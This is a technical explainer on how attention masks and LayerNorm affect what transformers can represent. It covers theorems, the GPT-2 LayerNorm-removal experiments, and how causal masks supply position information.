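# Attention masks and LayerNorm in transformers: what they let the network represent, and what they mean for reading attention weights

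## How attention, masks and LayerNorm work

A transformer is a neural network that assigns a vector to each fragment of a text and then updates those vectors layer by layer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and almost every large language model now uses some version of it. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions in the text, and a small feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. The attention mask determines which positions can draw on which others, and LayerNorm rescales each vector as it passes through the network.

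Do the mask and LayerNorm change what a transformer can represent, or do they only make it easier to train? Can the attention weights, which set how much each position draws on the others, explain why a model produced its output? Vaswani and colleagues touched on the second question when they introduced the transformer, suggesting that attention "could yield more interpretable models".

### From tokens to attention weights

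The fragments are tokens, usually words or parts of words. The network looks up a learned vector of $d$ numbers for each token ($d$ was 512 in the 2017 model). It then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, because nothing else in the design carries word order except some masks.

An attention step multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, set out the rest in what is now the usual notation:

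$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}},\qquad c_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j .$$

The score $s_{ij}$ is large when the query of token $i$ points the same way as the key of token $j$. The middle formula, the softmax, turns the scores of one token into attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The output $c_i$ is the weighted average of the value vectors. Queries and keys affect the output only through the weights, which don't depend on the value vectors.

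The divisor $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of coordinates in a key, keeps the scores from growing too large. If the coordinates of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so without the divisor, scores tend to be larger in magnitude when $d_k$ is larger. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients are close to zero.

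A model runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The 2017 model had eight heads of 64 dimensions each. It concatenated their outputs and multiplied the result by one more matrix.

The mask enters just before the softmax. Stack the queries, keys and value vectors as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and the whole step becomes, in the form that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives,

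$$\operatorname{Attn}(Q,K,V)=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+M\right)V .$$

The entry $M_{ij}$ is 0 if token $i$ may attend to token $j$ and $-\infty$ if it may not. Since $e^{-\infty}=0$, a forbidden pair gets weight 0. Applying the mask inside the softmax keeps the sum of the permitted tokens' weights at 1. Deleting the forbidden weights after the softmax would leave the rest summing to less than 1.

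### The mask as a matrix and as a graph

For four tokens, the matrices for full attention, causal attention and a causal sliding window of two tokens are

$$
\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad
\begin{pmatrix}0&-\infty&-\infty&-\infty\\0&0&-\infty&-\infty\\0&0&0&-\infty\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad
\begin{pmatrix}0&-\infty&-\infty&-\infty\\0&0&-\infty&-\infty\\-\infty&0&0&-\infty\\-\infty&-\infty&0&0\end{pmatrix}.
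$$

Encoders such as BERT, which process a finished text and classify it, use full attention. Models that generate text use the causal mask, because they are trained to predict the next token, and without the mask each position could attend to the token it is supposed to predict.

*On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) represents the same information as a directed graph. The tokens are the nodes, and an arrow runs from $j$ to $i$ whenever token $i$ may attend to token $j$. The three masks above have 16, 10 and 7 arrows, including each token's arrow to itself.

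The graph becomes useful once there is more than one layer. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) describes how information flows through a stack of layers as paths in this graph, with one arrow per layer. Token 1 reaches token 4 in one layer under the causal mask, but needs three under the sliding window, passing through tokens 2 and 3. Wu and colleagues call a token a centre node if arrows lead from it, directly or through other tokens, to every token in the sequence. Every token is a centre node under full attention, but only the first token is under either causal mask.

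Current models mix masks. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes an open model with about 7.4 billion parameters and 32 layers. Layers 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30 use the full causal mask, and the other 27 use a window of 128 tokens. Five window layers in a row can carry information across about 640 tokens, and the full-mask layer that follows can draw on any earlier token in a context of up to 256,000 tokens. Another scheme, which *Two Heads Are Better than One* (2025) defines formally, adds the first few tokens of the text (usually three to five) to every window. In the graph, this means an arrow from each of those tokens to every later one.

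### A causal example with three tokens

Suppose the scaled scores of three tokens, with one row per attending token, and their value vectors are

$$
S=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&2&1\\0&1.10&3\\0&0.69&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad
v_1=(4,0),\quad v_2=(0,4),\quad v_3=(4,4).
$$

The causal mask removes everything above the diagonal. Token 1 has only itself left, so its weight on itself is 1 whatever its score. Token 2 keeps the scores 0 and 1.10, whose exponentials are 1 and about 3, so its weights are 0.25 and 0.75. Token 3 keeps all three scores, with exponentials 1, 2 and 1. The weights and outputs are

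$$
A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.25&0.75&0\\0.25&0.5&0.25\end{pmatrix},\qquad
c_1=(4,0),\quad c_2=(1,3),\quad c_3=(2,3).
$$

Because of the mask, the highest score in the table, token 2's score of 3 for token 3, has no effect. Without the mask, token 2 would have given token 3 a weight of 0.83.

Some theorems use a strict causal mask, under which a token can attend only to earlier tokens, not to itself. Token 3 would then split its weight one third to two thirds between tokens 1 and 2. Token 1 would have nothing to attend to, and the softmax of a row of $-\infty$ is undefined. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) sets all the weights in such a row to 0 by convention, the only case in which a token's weights do not sum to 1. Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that every token can attend to itself.

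### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, proposed LayerNorm to shorten training, with recurrent networks chiefly in mind. For a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates,

$$
\operatorname{LN}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu\mathbf 1}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}+\beta,\qquad
\mu=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d x_i,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d (x_i-\mu)^2 .
$$

Here $\mathbf 1$ is the vector $(1,\dots,1)$, $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, and training sets the gain $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$. The small constant $\varepsilon$, which the 2016 formula did not have, prevents division by zero. LayerNorm computes the mean and variance over the coordinates of each token separately, so it moves no information between tokens.

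Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, guessed that subtracting the mean was dispensable and left it out:

$$
\operatorname{RMSNorm}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d x_i^2}} .
$$

In experiments, RMSNorm achieved accuracy comparable to LayerNorm's and reduced running time by 7% to 64%, depending on the model. It is now widely used, though *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) warns that dropping the mean subtraction may lose some optimisation benefits.

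What LayerNorm does to a vector has a simple geometric description, which Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023), in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, derive in two lines. Leave out gain, bias and $\varepsilon$. After the subtraction, the dot product with $\mathbf 1$ is

$$(x-\mu\mathbf 1)\cdot\mathbf 1=\sum_i x_i-d\mu=0,$$

so the vector now lies on the hyperplane orthogonal to $(1,\dots,1)$. The part that the subtraction removed, $\mu\mathbf 1$, points along $\mathbf 1$ itself, which makes the step an orthogonal projection. The length of what remains is

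$$\|x-\mu\mathbf 1\|=\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2}=\sqrt d\,\sigma ,$$

and dividing by $\sigma$ leaves a vector of length exactly $\sqrt d$. RMSNorm skips the projection and only does the scaling.

For $x=(9,3,1,3)$, the mean is 4 and the differences from the mean are $(5,-1,-3,-1)$. Their squares sum to 36, so $\sigma=\sqrt{36/4}=3$ and LayerNorm returns $(1.67,-0.33,-1,-0.33)$. These coordinates sum to 0, and the vector has length $2=\sqrt4$. RMSNorm uses the squares of $x$ itself, which sum to 100, so the root mean square is 5 and the result is $(1.8,0.6,0.2,0.6)$. This vector also has length 2, but its coordinates sum to 3.2, so it lies off the hyperplane where coordinates sum to 0.

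LayerNorm discards the vector's mean and spread. Doubling every coordinate of the example and then adding 10 gives $(28,16,12,16)$, which produces the same output as before. With RMSNorm, the doubling would not change the output, but adding 10 would.

The learned gains and biases change this geometry. A gain of $(2,1,1,1)$ turns the LayerNorm output above into $(3.33,-0.33,-1,-0.33)$, which has length 3.5 and no longer sums to 0. In general, the outputs lie on an ellipsoid, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves for both operations. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) adds that RMSNorm's outputs stay on a sphere only if all the gains have the same nonzero absolute value. The description in terms of a hyperplane and sphere is therefore exact at the start of training, when the gains are 1 and the biases are 0. After that, it holds only for the values before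 the gain and bias are applied.

Theorists argue over the constant $\varepsilon$, which limits how much LayerNorm can amplify small inputs. With $\varepsilon=0$, LayerNorm turns $(0.001,-0.001,0.001,-0.001)$ into $(1,-1,1,-1)$, and it would do so however small the entries were. With $\varepsilon=0.00001$, the outputs are about $\pm 0.3$ and shrink towards 0 as the input does. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Transformer Cookbook* that unlimited amplification may let a model express more complex functions, and that some published constructions depend on it.

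In their theorems, Wu and colleagues use "LayerNorm" to mean scaling each vector to length 1 without subtracting the mean, which is RMSNorm up to a constant factor.

### Where the normalisation sits

The feed-forward network, or MLP, applies two linear maps to each token separately and sets negative numbers to zero in between:

$$\operatorname{MLP}(x)=\max(0,\;xW_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2 .$$

In the 2017 model it widened the vector from 512 coordinates to 2,048 and narrowed it again. Around both the attention step and the MLP runs a residual connection, which adds the output of the step to its input so that earlier information carries forward. Designers have put the normalisation in two places. In the original arrangement, post-norm, it comes after the addition:

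$$h=\operatorname{LN}\big(x+\operatorname{Attn}(x)\big),\qquad x'=\operatorname{LN}\big(h+\operatorname{MLP}(h)\big).$$

In pre-norm it applies only to what enters each step, and one more LayerNorm follows the last layer:

$$h=x+\operatorname{Attn}\big(\operatorname{LN}(x)\big),\qquad x'=h+\operatorname{MLP}\big(\operatorname{LN}(h)\big).$$

A post-norm layer therefore outputs a normalised vector. In a pre-norm network, the running sum $x$ can grow, and it keeps the mean and length that LayerNorm removes from the input to each step. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang et al., 2020) showed that post-norm produces large gradients near the output at the start of training and that pre-norm does not.

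Yang and colleagues call pre-norm the current standard. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) reports experiments on pre-norm models that use RMSNorm throughout and also apply it to every query and key. Before any gain is applied, this extra normalization gives all queries and keys in a head the same length $\sqrt{d_k}$, so a score depends only on the angle between the query and the key and lies between $-\sqrt{d_k}$ and $\sqrt{d_k}$.

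In a pre-norm network, the choice between LayerNorm and RMSNorm matters less than you might expect from their formulas. Every step receives its input through LayerNorm, which ignores the mean, so removing the mean from the running sum changes no output. LayerNorm and RMSNorm give the same result on vectors with mean 0. *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (2023) uses this to convert a pre-norm model with LayerNorm into an equivalent one with RMSNorm.

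### Three meanings of "can represent"

Researchers who ask what a transformer can represent may mean any of three things. The oldest is expressivity, which is whether some setting of the parameters computes a given function or accepts exactly the strings of a given language. Researchers can prove such results without training a model, either by constructing suitable parameters or by showing that none exist. Kolaitis and Sengupta survey results of this kind. They leave LayerNorm out of their equations but remark that it can change expressivity drastically, depending on how one models it.

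Wu and colleagues also write about expressivity, but they study whether the token vectors stay distinct through many layers or approach one common vector, which is called rank collapse. They measure this by the distance of the token vectors from their average. Whether the tokens stay distinct and what the network can compute are separate questions. A stack of layers that copies its input keeps the tokens as distinct as they were but computes nothing of interest, and a theorem about the limit of infinite depth does not apply to a network that needs only two layers.

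The remaining meaning is that training finds parameters that compute the function. Training cannot find such parameters if none exist, but it can also fail to find them when they do. The standard example is parity, which asks whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, so flipping any single bit changes the answer. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) uses parity to distinguish the parameters that exist from those that training can reach. In a simpler example, Xiong and colleagues trained a post-norm transformer to translate German into English, once with warm-up, where the learning rate rises slowly from near zero, and once without it. The translations scored around 34 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, with warm-up and 8.45 without it. Both runs used the same architecture, so the set of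 functions the network could compute was also the same.

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) notes that much of the theoretical literature treats expressivity rather than learnability. Disputes about masks and LayerNorm often depend on which of the two is meant. Brody and colleagues use "expressivity" in their title, but they also say that LayerNorm "makes it easier for the Transformer to learn certain functions during training", and they concede that an ordinary linear layer could perform the projection onto the hyperplane. A critic could cite that concession to argue that the projection adds no expressivity in the strict sense, and Brody and colleagues could agree and still be right that it speeds up learning. Their argument about scaling does concern expressivity in the strict sense. They argue that without scaling, some keys are "unselectable" because no query can give them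 the highest weight. This would limit what one attention step can compute under any parameters, so a faster optimiser would not remove the limit.

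## The case that masks and LayerNorm add no representational power

Suppose that for every transformer with LayerNorm there is one without it that gives the same output on every input, and that the same holds for transformers with and without a causal mask. LayerNorm and the mask would then add nothing to expressivity, and their usefulness would have to come from somewhere else, such as easier training or lower cost. Theorists have proved both statements under certain assumptions, and experimenters have removed LayerNorm from trained language models that went on working. (The claim that LayerNorm plays no role in rank collapse is a separate one.)

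### LayerNorm as a lookup table

Computers store numbers with limited precision. If each coordinate takes $b$ bits, a vector of $d$ coordinates has at most $2^{bd}$ possible values. LayerNorm assigns an output to each of them, so you could write the whole function as a finite table. A wide enough MLP can represent any finite table by devoting some hidden units to each possible input and setting their outgoing weights to produce the matching output. This argument doesn't cover constructions that need unbounded precision, which no real computer has.

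*Encoder-Decoder Transformers* uses this idea to prove that a stack of decoder layers without LayerNorm can simulate a decoder layer with it. In a post-norm layer, the LayerNorm after attention comes just before the MLP, so the MLP can hold the table and an added layer can do the MLP's original work. For a pre-norm layer, the added layer goes in front and its MLP holds the table.

The converse takes more ingenuity, since a network that contains LayerNorm can't switch it off. The proof stores every vector next to its own negative, which makes the mean 0. Queries and keys read only the original half, so the attention weights stay the same. The value matrix writes each result together with its negative, which preserves the mirroring. Spare coordinates then bring all the vectors to one length. For example, $(3,1)$ and $(1,0)$ become

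$$(3,1,0,-3,-1,0)\quad\text{and}\quad(1,0,3,-1,0,-3).$$

Both vectors have mean 0 and variance $20/6$, so LayerNorm divides both by about 1.83. A gain of the same size undoes the division, so LayerNorm returns its input unchanged. The proof uses an MLP to set the spare coordinates, but it doesn't show how they get the right values in post-norm, where LayerNorm acts on the sum of the input and the attention output before the MLP runs.

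The table may need $2^{32}$ entries, about 4.3 billion, for 8 coordinates of 4 bits each. For the 512 coordinates of the 2017 transformer at 16 bits each, the number of entries has 2,467 digits. The theorem assumes only a "sufficiently wide" MLP, so it establishes equal expressivity but not equal size. Someone who thinks LayerNorm matters can accept the theorem and still argue that any network we could build needs LayerNorm.

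That reply goes too far, because a table is the crudest way to compute LayerNorm. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) uses the table argument when precision is constant and a different one when the number of bits grows with the length of the text. The second argument is that LayerNorm consists of operations such as addition, division and square roots, which threshold circuits can compute with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows only polynomially. A threshold gate checks whether enough of its inputs are on. An MLP can imitate such gates, which suggests that a few extra layers of moderate size could replace the astronomically large table. Neither proof establishes how many units the smallest replacement would need.

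### Simulating full attention under a causal mask

Under a causal mask, token 1 can never draw on token 3, however many layers the network has. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) works around this restriction by appending blank padding tokens to the text. Because the padding comes last, it can attend to the whole text.

Their proof uses averaging hard attention, an idealisation in which a token splits its attention equally among the tokens with the highest score and gives the others nothing. To simulate an unmasked transformer with $\ell$ layers on $n$ tokens, they append $\ell$ blocks of $n$ padding tokens. With three tokens and two layers, the sequence looks like this:

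| Positions | Role | Attend to |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | the text | |
| 4–6 | block 1, holds the text after layer 1 | positions 1–3 |
| 7–9 | block 2, holds the text after layer 2 | positions 4–6 |

Position 4 stands for token 1 but, unlike position 1, can attend to token 3. After the second layer, position 7 holds what token 1 would have held after two layers of full attention. The mask permits all of this attention because each block attends only to the block before it.

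To direct attention to the right block, Merrill and Sabharwal encode a block number $z$ as the vector $(z,1,-z,-1)$, scaled to a fixed length. Call this $\phi(z)$. If the length is 1, the dot product of $\phi(1)$ with itself is 1, with $\phi(2)$ it is 0.95, and with $\phi(0)$ it is 0.71. Where $b_i$ is the block of token $i$, the construction adds

$$C\,\phi(b_i-1)\cdot\phi(b_j)$$

to the score of token $i$ for token $j$. The constant $C$ is so large that only tokens in the preceding block can reach the highest score. Among those tokens the added term is the same, so the original scores decide.

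The proof skips a step. Position 4 needs token 1's vector to form token 1's query, but position 4 starts out as a blank. Adding a first layer that copies the text into every block would fix this. Block 2 could then compute layer 1 alongside block 1 and have its own vectors ready for layer 2.

The main drawback of the construction is the length it adds. For a text of 4,096 tokens and a model with 32 layers, it appends 131,072 padding tokens, so each layer has to score more than 540 times as many pairs of tokens as the unmasked model. This hardly matters in theory, because at fixed depth the padding grows only in proportion to the text. Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that once a transformer of fixed depth can use at least that much padding, removing the mask doesn't let it recognise any more languages.

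Svete and Sabharwal (2025), in *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, adapt the construction to fixed precision and prove the reverse, that an unmasked transformer can simulate a causal one. They lay out $N$ blocks for a text of $N$ tokens, and block $k$ uses only the first $k$ tokens, so token $k$ can attend to the whole block without seeing later tokens. The earlier tokens in block $k$ do attend to tokens after them, so an extra layer after each original layer overwrites them with the correct versions from their own blocks. With a copying layer at the start, $L$ layers become $2L+1$. The blocks take $N^2$ positions in total, or about 16.8 million for a text of 4,096 tokens.

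Ordinary language models don't use this much padding, so the simulations don't show whether the mask matters for them. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* cites earlier proofs that transformers with a strict causal mask are strictly more expressive than transformers whose tokens may also attend to themselves, so changing only the mask's diagonal can change expressivity.

The case against masks also depends on LayerNorm. The vector $(z,1,-z,-1)$ has mean 0, and LayerNorm's division gives $\phi(z)$ its fixed length. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore use LayerNorm to show that the mask is unnecessary. Svete and colleagues reuse some constructions that rely on the same encoding. For those, they show that LayerNorm adds no power beyond that of threshold circuits, but they don't show that the transformer would do as well without it. Svete and Sabharwal avoid the encoding by giving each token its block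 number in binary, along with its position. A fixed-precision transformer couldn't compute these numbers itself, so some of the network's power comes from being given them.

### Taking LayerNorm out of GPT-2

The lookup table shows that some network without LayerNorm exists, possibly an enormous one. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether trained models could do without LayerNorm at their original size, using the four GPT-2 models (124 million to 1.5 billion parameters).

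They kept the mean subtraction, the gain and the bias, because the neighbouring matrices can absorb all three. They replaced only the standard deviation, using its average at the time of removal as a constant for all tokens. If one token has a standard deviation of 2 and another of 4, LayerNorm brings them to the same length. The substitute divides both by 3, so the second stays twice as long as the first.

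Doing this everywhere at once damaged the models beyond repair. Baroni and colleagues therefore replaced one LayerNorm at a time, fine-tuning the model on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, before replacing the next. They started with the LayerNorms before the MLPs, then moved to those before attention, where they treated the inputs to queries and keys separately from the inputs to values, and finished with the LayerNorm before the output. They also added a penalty that pushed the standard deviations of different tokens towards a common value. An early version without the penalty worked only for the smallest model.

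Fine-tuning took between 300 steps (Small) and 800 steps (XL). As a control, Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned copies with LayerNorm in place for the same number of steps. The losses on held-out OpenWebText, and the gap on a filtered version of the Pile (a broader text collection), were as follows:

| GPT-2 model | Original | Fine-tuned, with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned, without LayerNorm | Gap, OpenWebText | Gap, filtered Pile |
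|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 | 0.086 |
| Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 | 0.096 |
| Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Each gap compares the model without LayerNorm to the better of the other two models, which on the filtered Pile was always the original. The fine-tuned control isolates the effect of LayerNorm better, and against it the Pile gaps shrink to between 0.01 and 0.06.

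The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. A gap of 0.025 means that the geometric mean of this probability is about 2.5% lower. Going from Large to XL lowers the control's loss by 0.144, so removing LayerNorm from XL raises the loss by about a sixth as much.

Baroni and colleagues conclude that "LN cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". Their experiment is strong evidence that networks don't need to be much larger to work without LayerNorm. The networks without it have the same width and depth as the originals and no room for giant tables, yet they predict text almost as well. But longer fine-tuning didn't close the remaining gap, which Baroni and colleagues read as a small, persistent benefit of LayerNorm.

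The results also depend on filtering the Pile to remove sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, such as certain control characters. On the unfiltered Pile, the XL model without LayerNorm has a mean loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original. The median rises only from 1.01 to 1.09, so a tiny number of sequences must account for nearly all of the increase in the mean, and the model is extremely overconfident on them. One plausible reason is that dividing by a constant, unlike LayerNorm, doesn't limit the length of the final vector and therefore the size of the output scores.

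Milder overconfidence shows up on ordinary text too. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. The calibration error, the average difference between confidence and accuracy, rose to 0.034 from about 0.019. (The paper prints 0.0019 for the original, but gives a confidence interval from 0.018 to 0.020.)

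A few "confidence neurons" in the last MLP are part of the explanation. They raise or lower all output scores by nearly the same amount, which the softmax cancels. They also lengthen the final vector, so LayerNorm divides by a larger number, everything else in the vector shrinks and the prediction becomes less certain. When Baroni and colleagues fixed three such neurons at their average activation, the original model's loss went up, but the loss of the model without LayerNorm didn't change.

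So GPT-2 used LayerNorm's division to compute something, and fine-tuning didn't produce a full substitute. This makes it hard to argue that LayerNorm computes nothing in a trained network, though it doesn't refute the simulation theorems, since an MLP could in principle regulate confidence in another way.

### What removal did for interpretability

LayerNorm makes it harder to trace an output back to parts of the network, because every part affects the standard deviation that divides the contributions of all the others. Baroni and colleagues hoped that removing LayerNorm would make tools for this kind of tracing more accurate.

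Removing LayerNorm made direct logit attribution exact. This method estimates how much one attention head contributes directly to an output score while holding LayerNorm's divisor fixed, although removing the head would change the divisor. On 1,000 sequences, the estimates were off by an average of 49% of the true effect for the original GPT-2 Small and 58% for the fine-tuned control. Without LayerNorm, the error was necessarily 0 because the output scores are then a linear function of what the heads contribute.

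In activation patching, a researcher copies an internal vector from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measures how the output changes. Attribution patching estimates that change from gradients, which takes much less compute but is often inaccurate. Researchers had suspected that LayerNorm caused the errors. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 prompts where the model has to work out which of two names comes next, and removing LayerNorm didn't make the estimates more accurate. The errors may instead come from the other nonlinear parts, the softmax and the MLPs.

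They also looked at attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention but contribute little to the output. In GPT-2 the sink is usually the first token, whose vector grows far longer than the rest. Its length reached about 3,600 in the Medium models with LayerNorm but stayed between roughly 300 and 500 in the one without LayerNorm. But the share of heads that gave the first token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%. Most of the sinks remained, so anyone reading attention weights in a model without LayerNorm would still have to account for them.

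### Replacing LayerNorm before training

Baroni and colleagues started from GPT-2 weights that OpenAI had trained with LayerNorm, so their result can't show whether training could have found good weights without it. Testing that requires models that never had LayerNorm.

Zhu and colleagues (2025) proposed such a model in *Transformers without Normalization*. They put a function called Dynamic Tanh where LayerNorm would be, which *SCALAR* (2025) gives as

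$$\operatorname{DyT}(x)=\tanh(\alpha x)\odot\gamma+\beta ,$$

with a single number $\alpha$ that sets the steepness. The function treats each coordinate separately and computes no mean or standard deviation. Zhu and colleagues chose it after noticing that LayerNorm in trained transformers often maps inputs to outputs along an S-shaped curve like that of tanh. According to *SCALAR*, their models matched or exceeded normalised ones.

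If so, training doesn't depend on everything LayerNorm does. Unlike LayerNorm, Dynamic Tanh gives a different output when its input doubles, so the network can evidently do without scale invariance. But like LayerNorm, Dynamic Tanh bounds the activations. Before gain and bias, its outputs lie between $-1$ and 1, and LayerNorm's can't exceed $\sqrt{d-1}$ in absolute value, which is about 22.6 for $d=512$. The constant divisor in the modified GPT-2 models sets no limit. Dynamic Tanh is thus evidence that training can do without statistical normalisation, but it isn't evidence about whether training needs a bound.

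*Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) describes a systematic search for better functions of the same kind. The best one, Derf, consistently beat both LayerNorm and Dynamic Tanh in the reported experiments. The Derf models had a higher training loss than the normalised ones but did better on new data. This agrees with the view that LayerNorm helps a network fit its training data, but it does not show whether the normalised networks fit better because they can represent more or because they are easier to optimise.

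Baroni and colleagues cite work from 2024 that trained toy language models from scratch without normalisation or any replacement for it, but they expect the method to work only for small models. They also note that developers of state-of-the-art models still used normalisation in 2025.

### Separating computing from training

One way to test whether a network needs LayerNorm is to train a network without it to reproduce a normalised model's output probabilities. This student network should be the same size as the normalised model, start from the modified GPT-2 weights, and see plenty of the rare tokens that caused trouble on the Pile. If the gap and the overconfidence disappear, suitable weights exist and the earlier fine-tuning did not find them. If they remain, the next step is to widen the student until they disappear. The extra width would put an upper limit on how much is needed to replace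 LayerNorm, which the lookup-table theorem does not determine. If the student failed at every width, the test would be inconclusive, because the training could be at fault.

To test whether a network needs LayerNorm to train from random starting weights, one could train the same architecture in three versions, one with LayerNorm, one with Dynamic Tanh and one that only divides by a constant, tuning the learning rate and warm-up separately for each. Good weights exist for the version with the constant, because the modified GPT-2 models have the same architecture and work nearly as well as the originals. If that version failed to train while the other two succeeded, the result would show that LayerNorm, or at least some bound on the activations, helps training reach weights that the network could have used without it.

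## The case that the mask decides what can be represented

With enough blank padding, a causal transformer can imitate full attention. But ordinary texts have no padding, and on them the mask can change what a transformer can represent, whatever its parameters. This effect is clearest in transformers without position encodings, the vectors that mark each token's place in the text. For several kinds of mask, theorists have worked out exactly which languages these transformers can recognise.

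### Order from the mask

Reorder the tokens of a text so that position $i$ now holds what position $\pi(i)$ held before. Without a mask or position encodings, the new attention output at position $i$ is

$$c'_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{s_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}}\,v_{\pi(j)}}{\sum_m e^{s_{\pi(i)\pi(m)}}}=c_{\pi(i)} .$$

As $j$ runs over all positions, so does $\pi(j)$, so both sums contain the old terms in a new order. Each token therefore has the same output at its new position. The MLP, LayerNorm and the residual connection work on each token separately, so the same is true of the whole stack. If we read the network's decision from a special end token, it is the same for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". Lin and Barcelo (2025) state in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* that such a network recognises only permutation-invariant languages, which contain every reordering of each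 of their strings.

A causal mask stops the sum at $j=i$, which breaks the symmetry even with two tokens. Suppose tokens $a$ and $b$ have different value vectors, $v_a$ and $v_b$. In the text $ab$, token $a$ attends only to itself and outputs $v_a$. In $ba$, it outputs $\alpha v_b+(1-\alpha)v_a$ with $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1, which is a different vector.

Computing the answer at the end token takes one more layer. In the first layer, the end token attends to all the tokens before it and averages them without regard to order. In the second, it averages vectors that already depend on the tokens before them, so the result can reflect order.

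The symmetry proof assumes exact arithmetic. Computers round after every addition, and *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* gives an example in a small number format where $(1+4)+5=10$ but $1+(4+5)=8$, because 9 rounds to 8. Rounding can therefore make unmasked attention depend on token order, unless the computer always adds the numbers in a fixed order, such as from smallest to largest. The proof also doesn't cover hard attention that breaks ties in favour of the leftmost token, since that rule depends on order.

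### Reading a position

A causal mask can also tell a token exactly where it is. Suppose the text opens with a special start token whose value is 1, every other token has value 0, and all scores are equal. Token $i$ then spreads its attention evenly over $i$ tokens and gives the start token a weight of $1/i$, so its output is

$$c_i=\frac1i\cdot 1+\frac{i-1}{i}\cdot 0=\frac1i .$$

The token at position $i$ gets the value $1/i$, so the fourth token gets 0.25 and the tenth gets 0.1. Later layers can use these numbers as position labels. The *Transformer Cookbook*, by Yang and colleagues, lists this recipe and notes that several published constructions depend on the value $1/i$.

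The labels get closer together as the text gets longer. Neighbouring labels differ by $1/(i(i+1))$, which is about one millionth at position 1,000. In the standard 16-bit floating-point format, some neighbours round to the same number by about position 1,500. In bfloat16, which uses fewer bits for precision, this happens by about position 200. To track exact positions further along, a network has to store the count in another way.

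Early experiments suggested that trained models do get position information from the mask. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv et al., 2022) reported that causal language models without positional encodings were competitive with standard ones. Probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal vectors, could recover information about absolute position. Haviv and colleagues conjectured that causal attention lets each token infer how many others precede it. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad et al., 2023) tested causal models on reasoning and arithmetic problems longer than those in training, and found that models without positional encodings did better than those with commonly used encodings.

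Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, trained causal models without positional encodings to recognise strings that begin with $b$. The best run made no errors on strings longer than any in training. Earlier researchers had constructed unmasked transformers for this task but had trouble training them. Li and Cotterell suggest that masking may be a more robust source of position information than positional encodings, though they are comparing two studies with different set-ups.

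### How many layers information needs

A token can use another token only if a path of arrows connects them in the mask's graph. Under a causal sliding window of $w$ tokens, counting the token itself, information moves at most $w-1$ positions per layer. Two tokens $D$ positions apart therefore need

$$\left\lceil \frac{D}{w-1}\right\rceil$$

layers. On their own, ZGCM-1's 27 layers with a window of 128 could carry information across 3,429 positions. Getting from the first to the last token of its 256,000-token context would take 2,016 such layers, or a single layer with the full causal mask.

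Reachability limits what a sparse mask can do, but some sparse masks still leave a transformer highly expressive. *O(n) Connections are Expressive Enough* (Yun et al., 2020) proves that sparse transformers can approximate any continuous function between sequences of a fixed length as closely as desired, provided the mask meets three conditions. Every token must be able to attend to itself, a chain of attention links must visit every token exactly once, and after some number of layers every token must be able to draw on every other. A window that extends in both directions meets these conditions, but a causal mask fails the last one.

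Under the theorem, the network can grow with the length of the text and the accuracy required. A deployed model has a fixed number of layers and handles texts of many lengths, so the more relevant question is what one network can do on texts of all those lengths.

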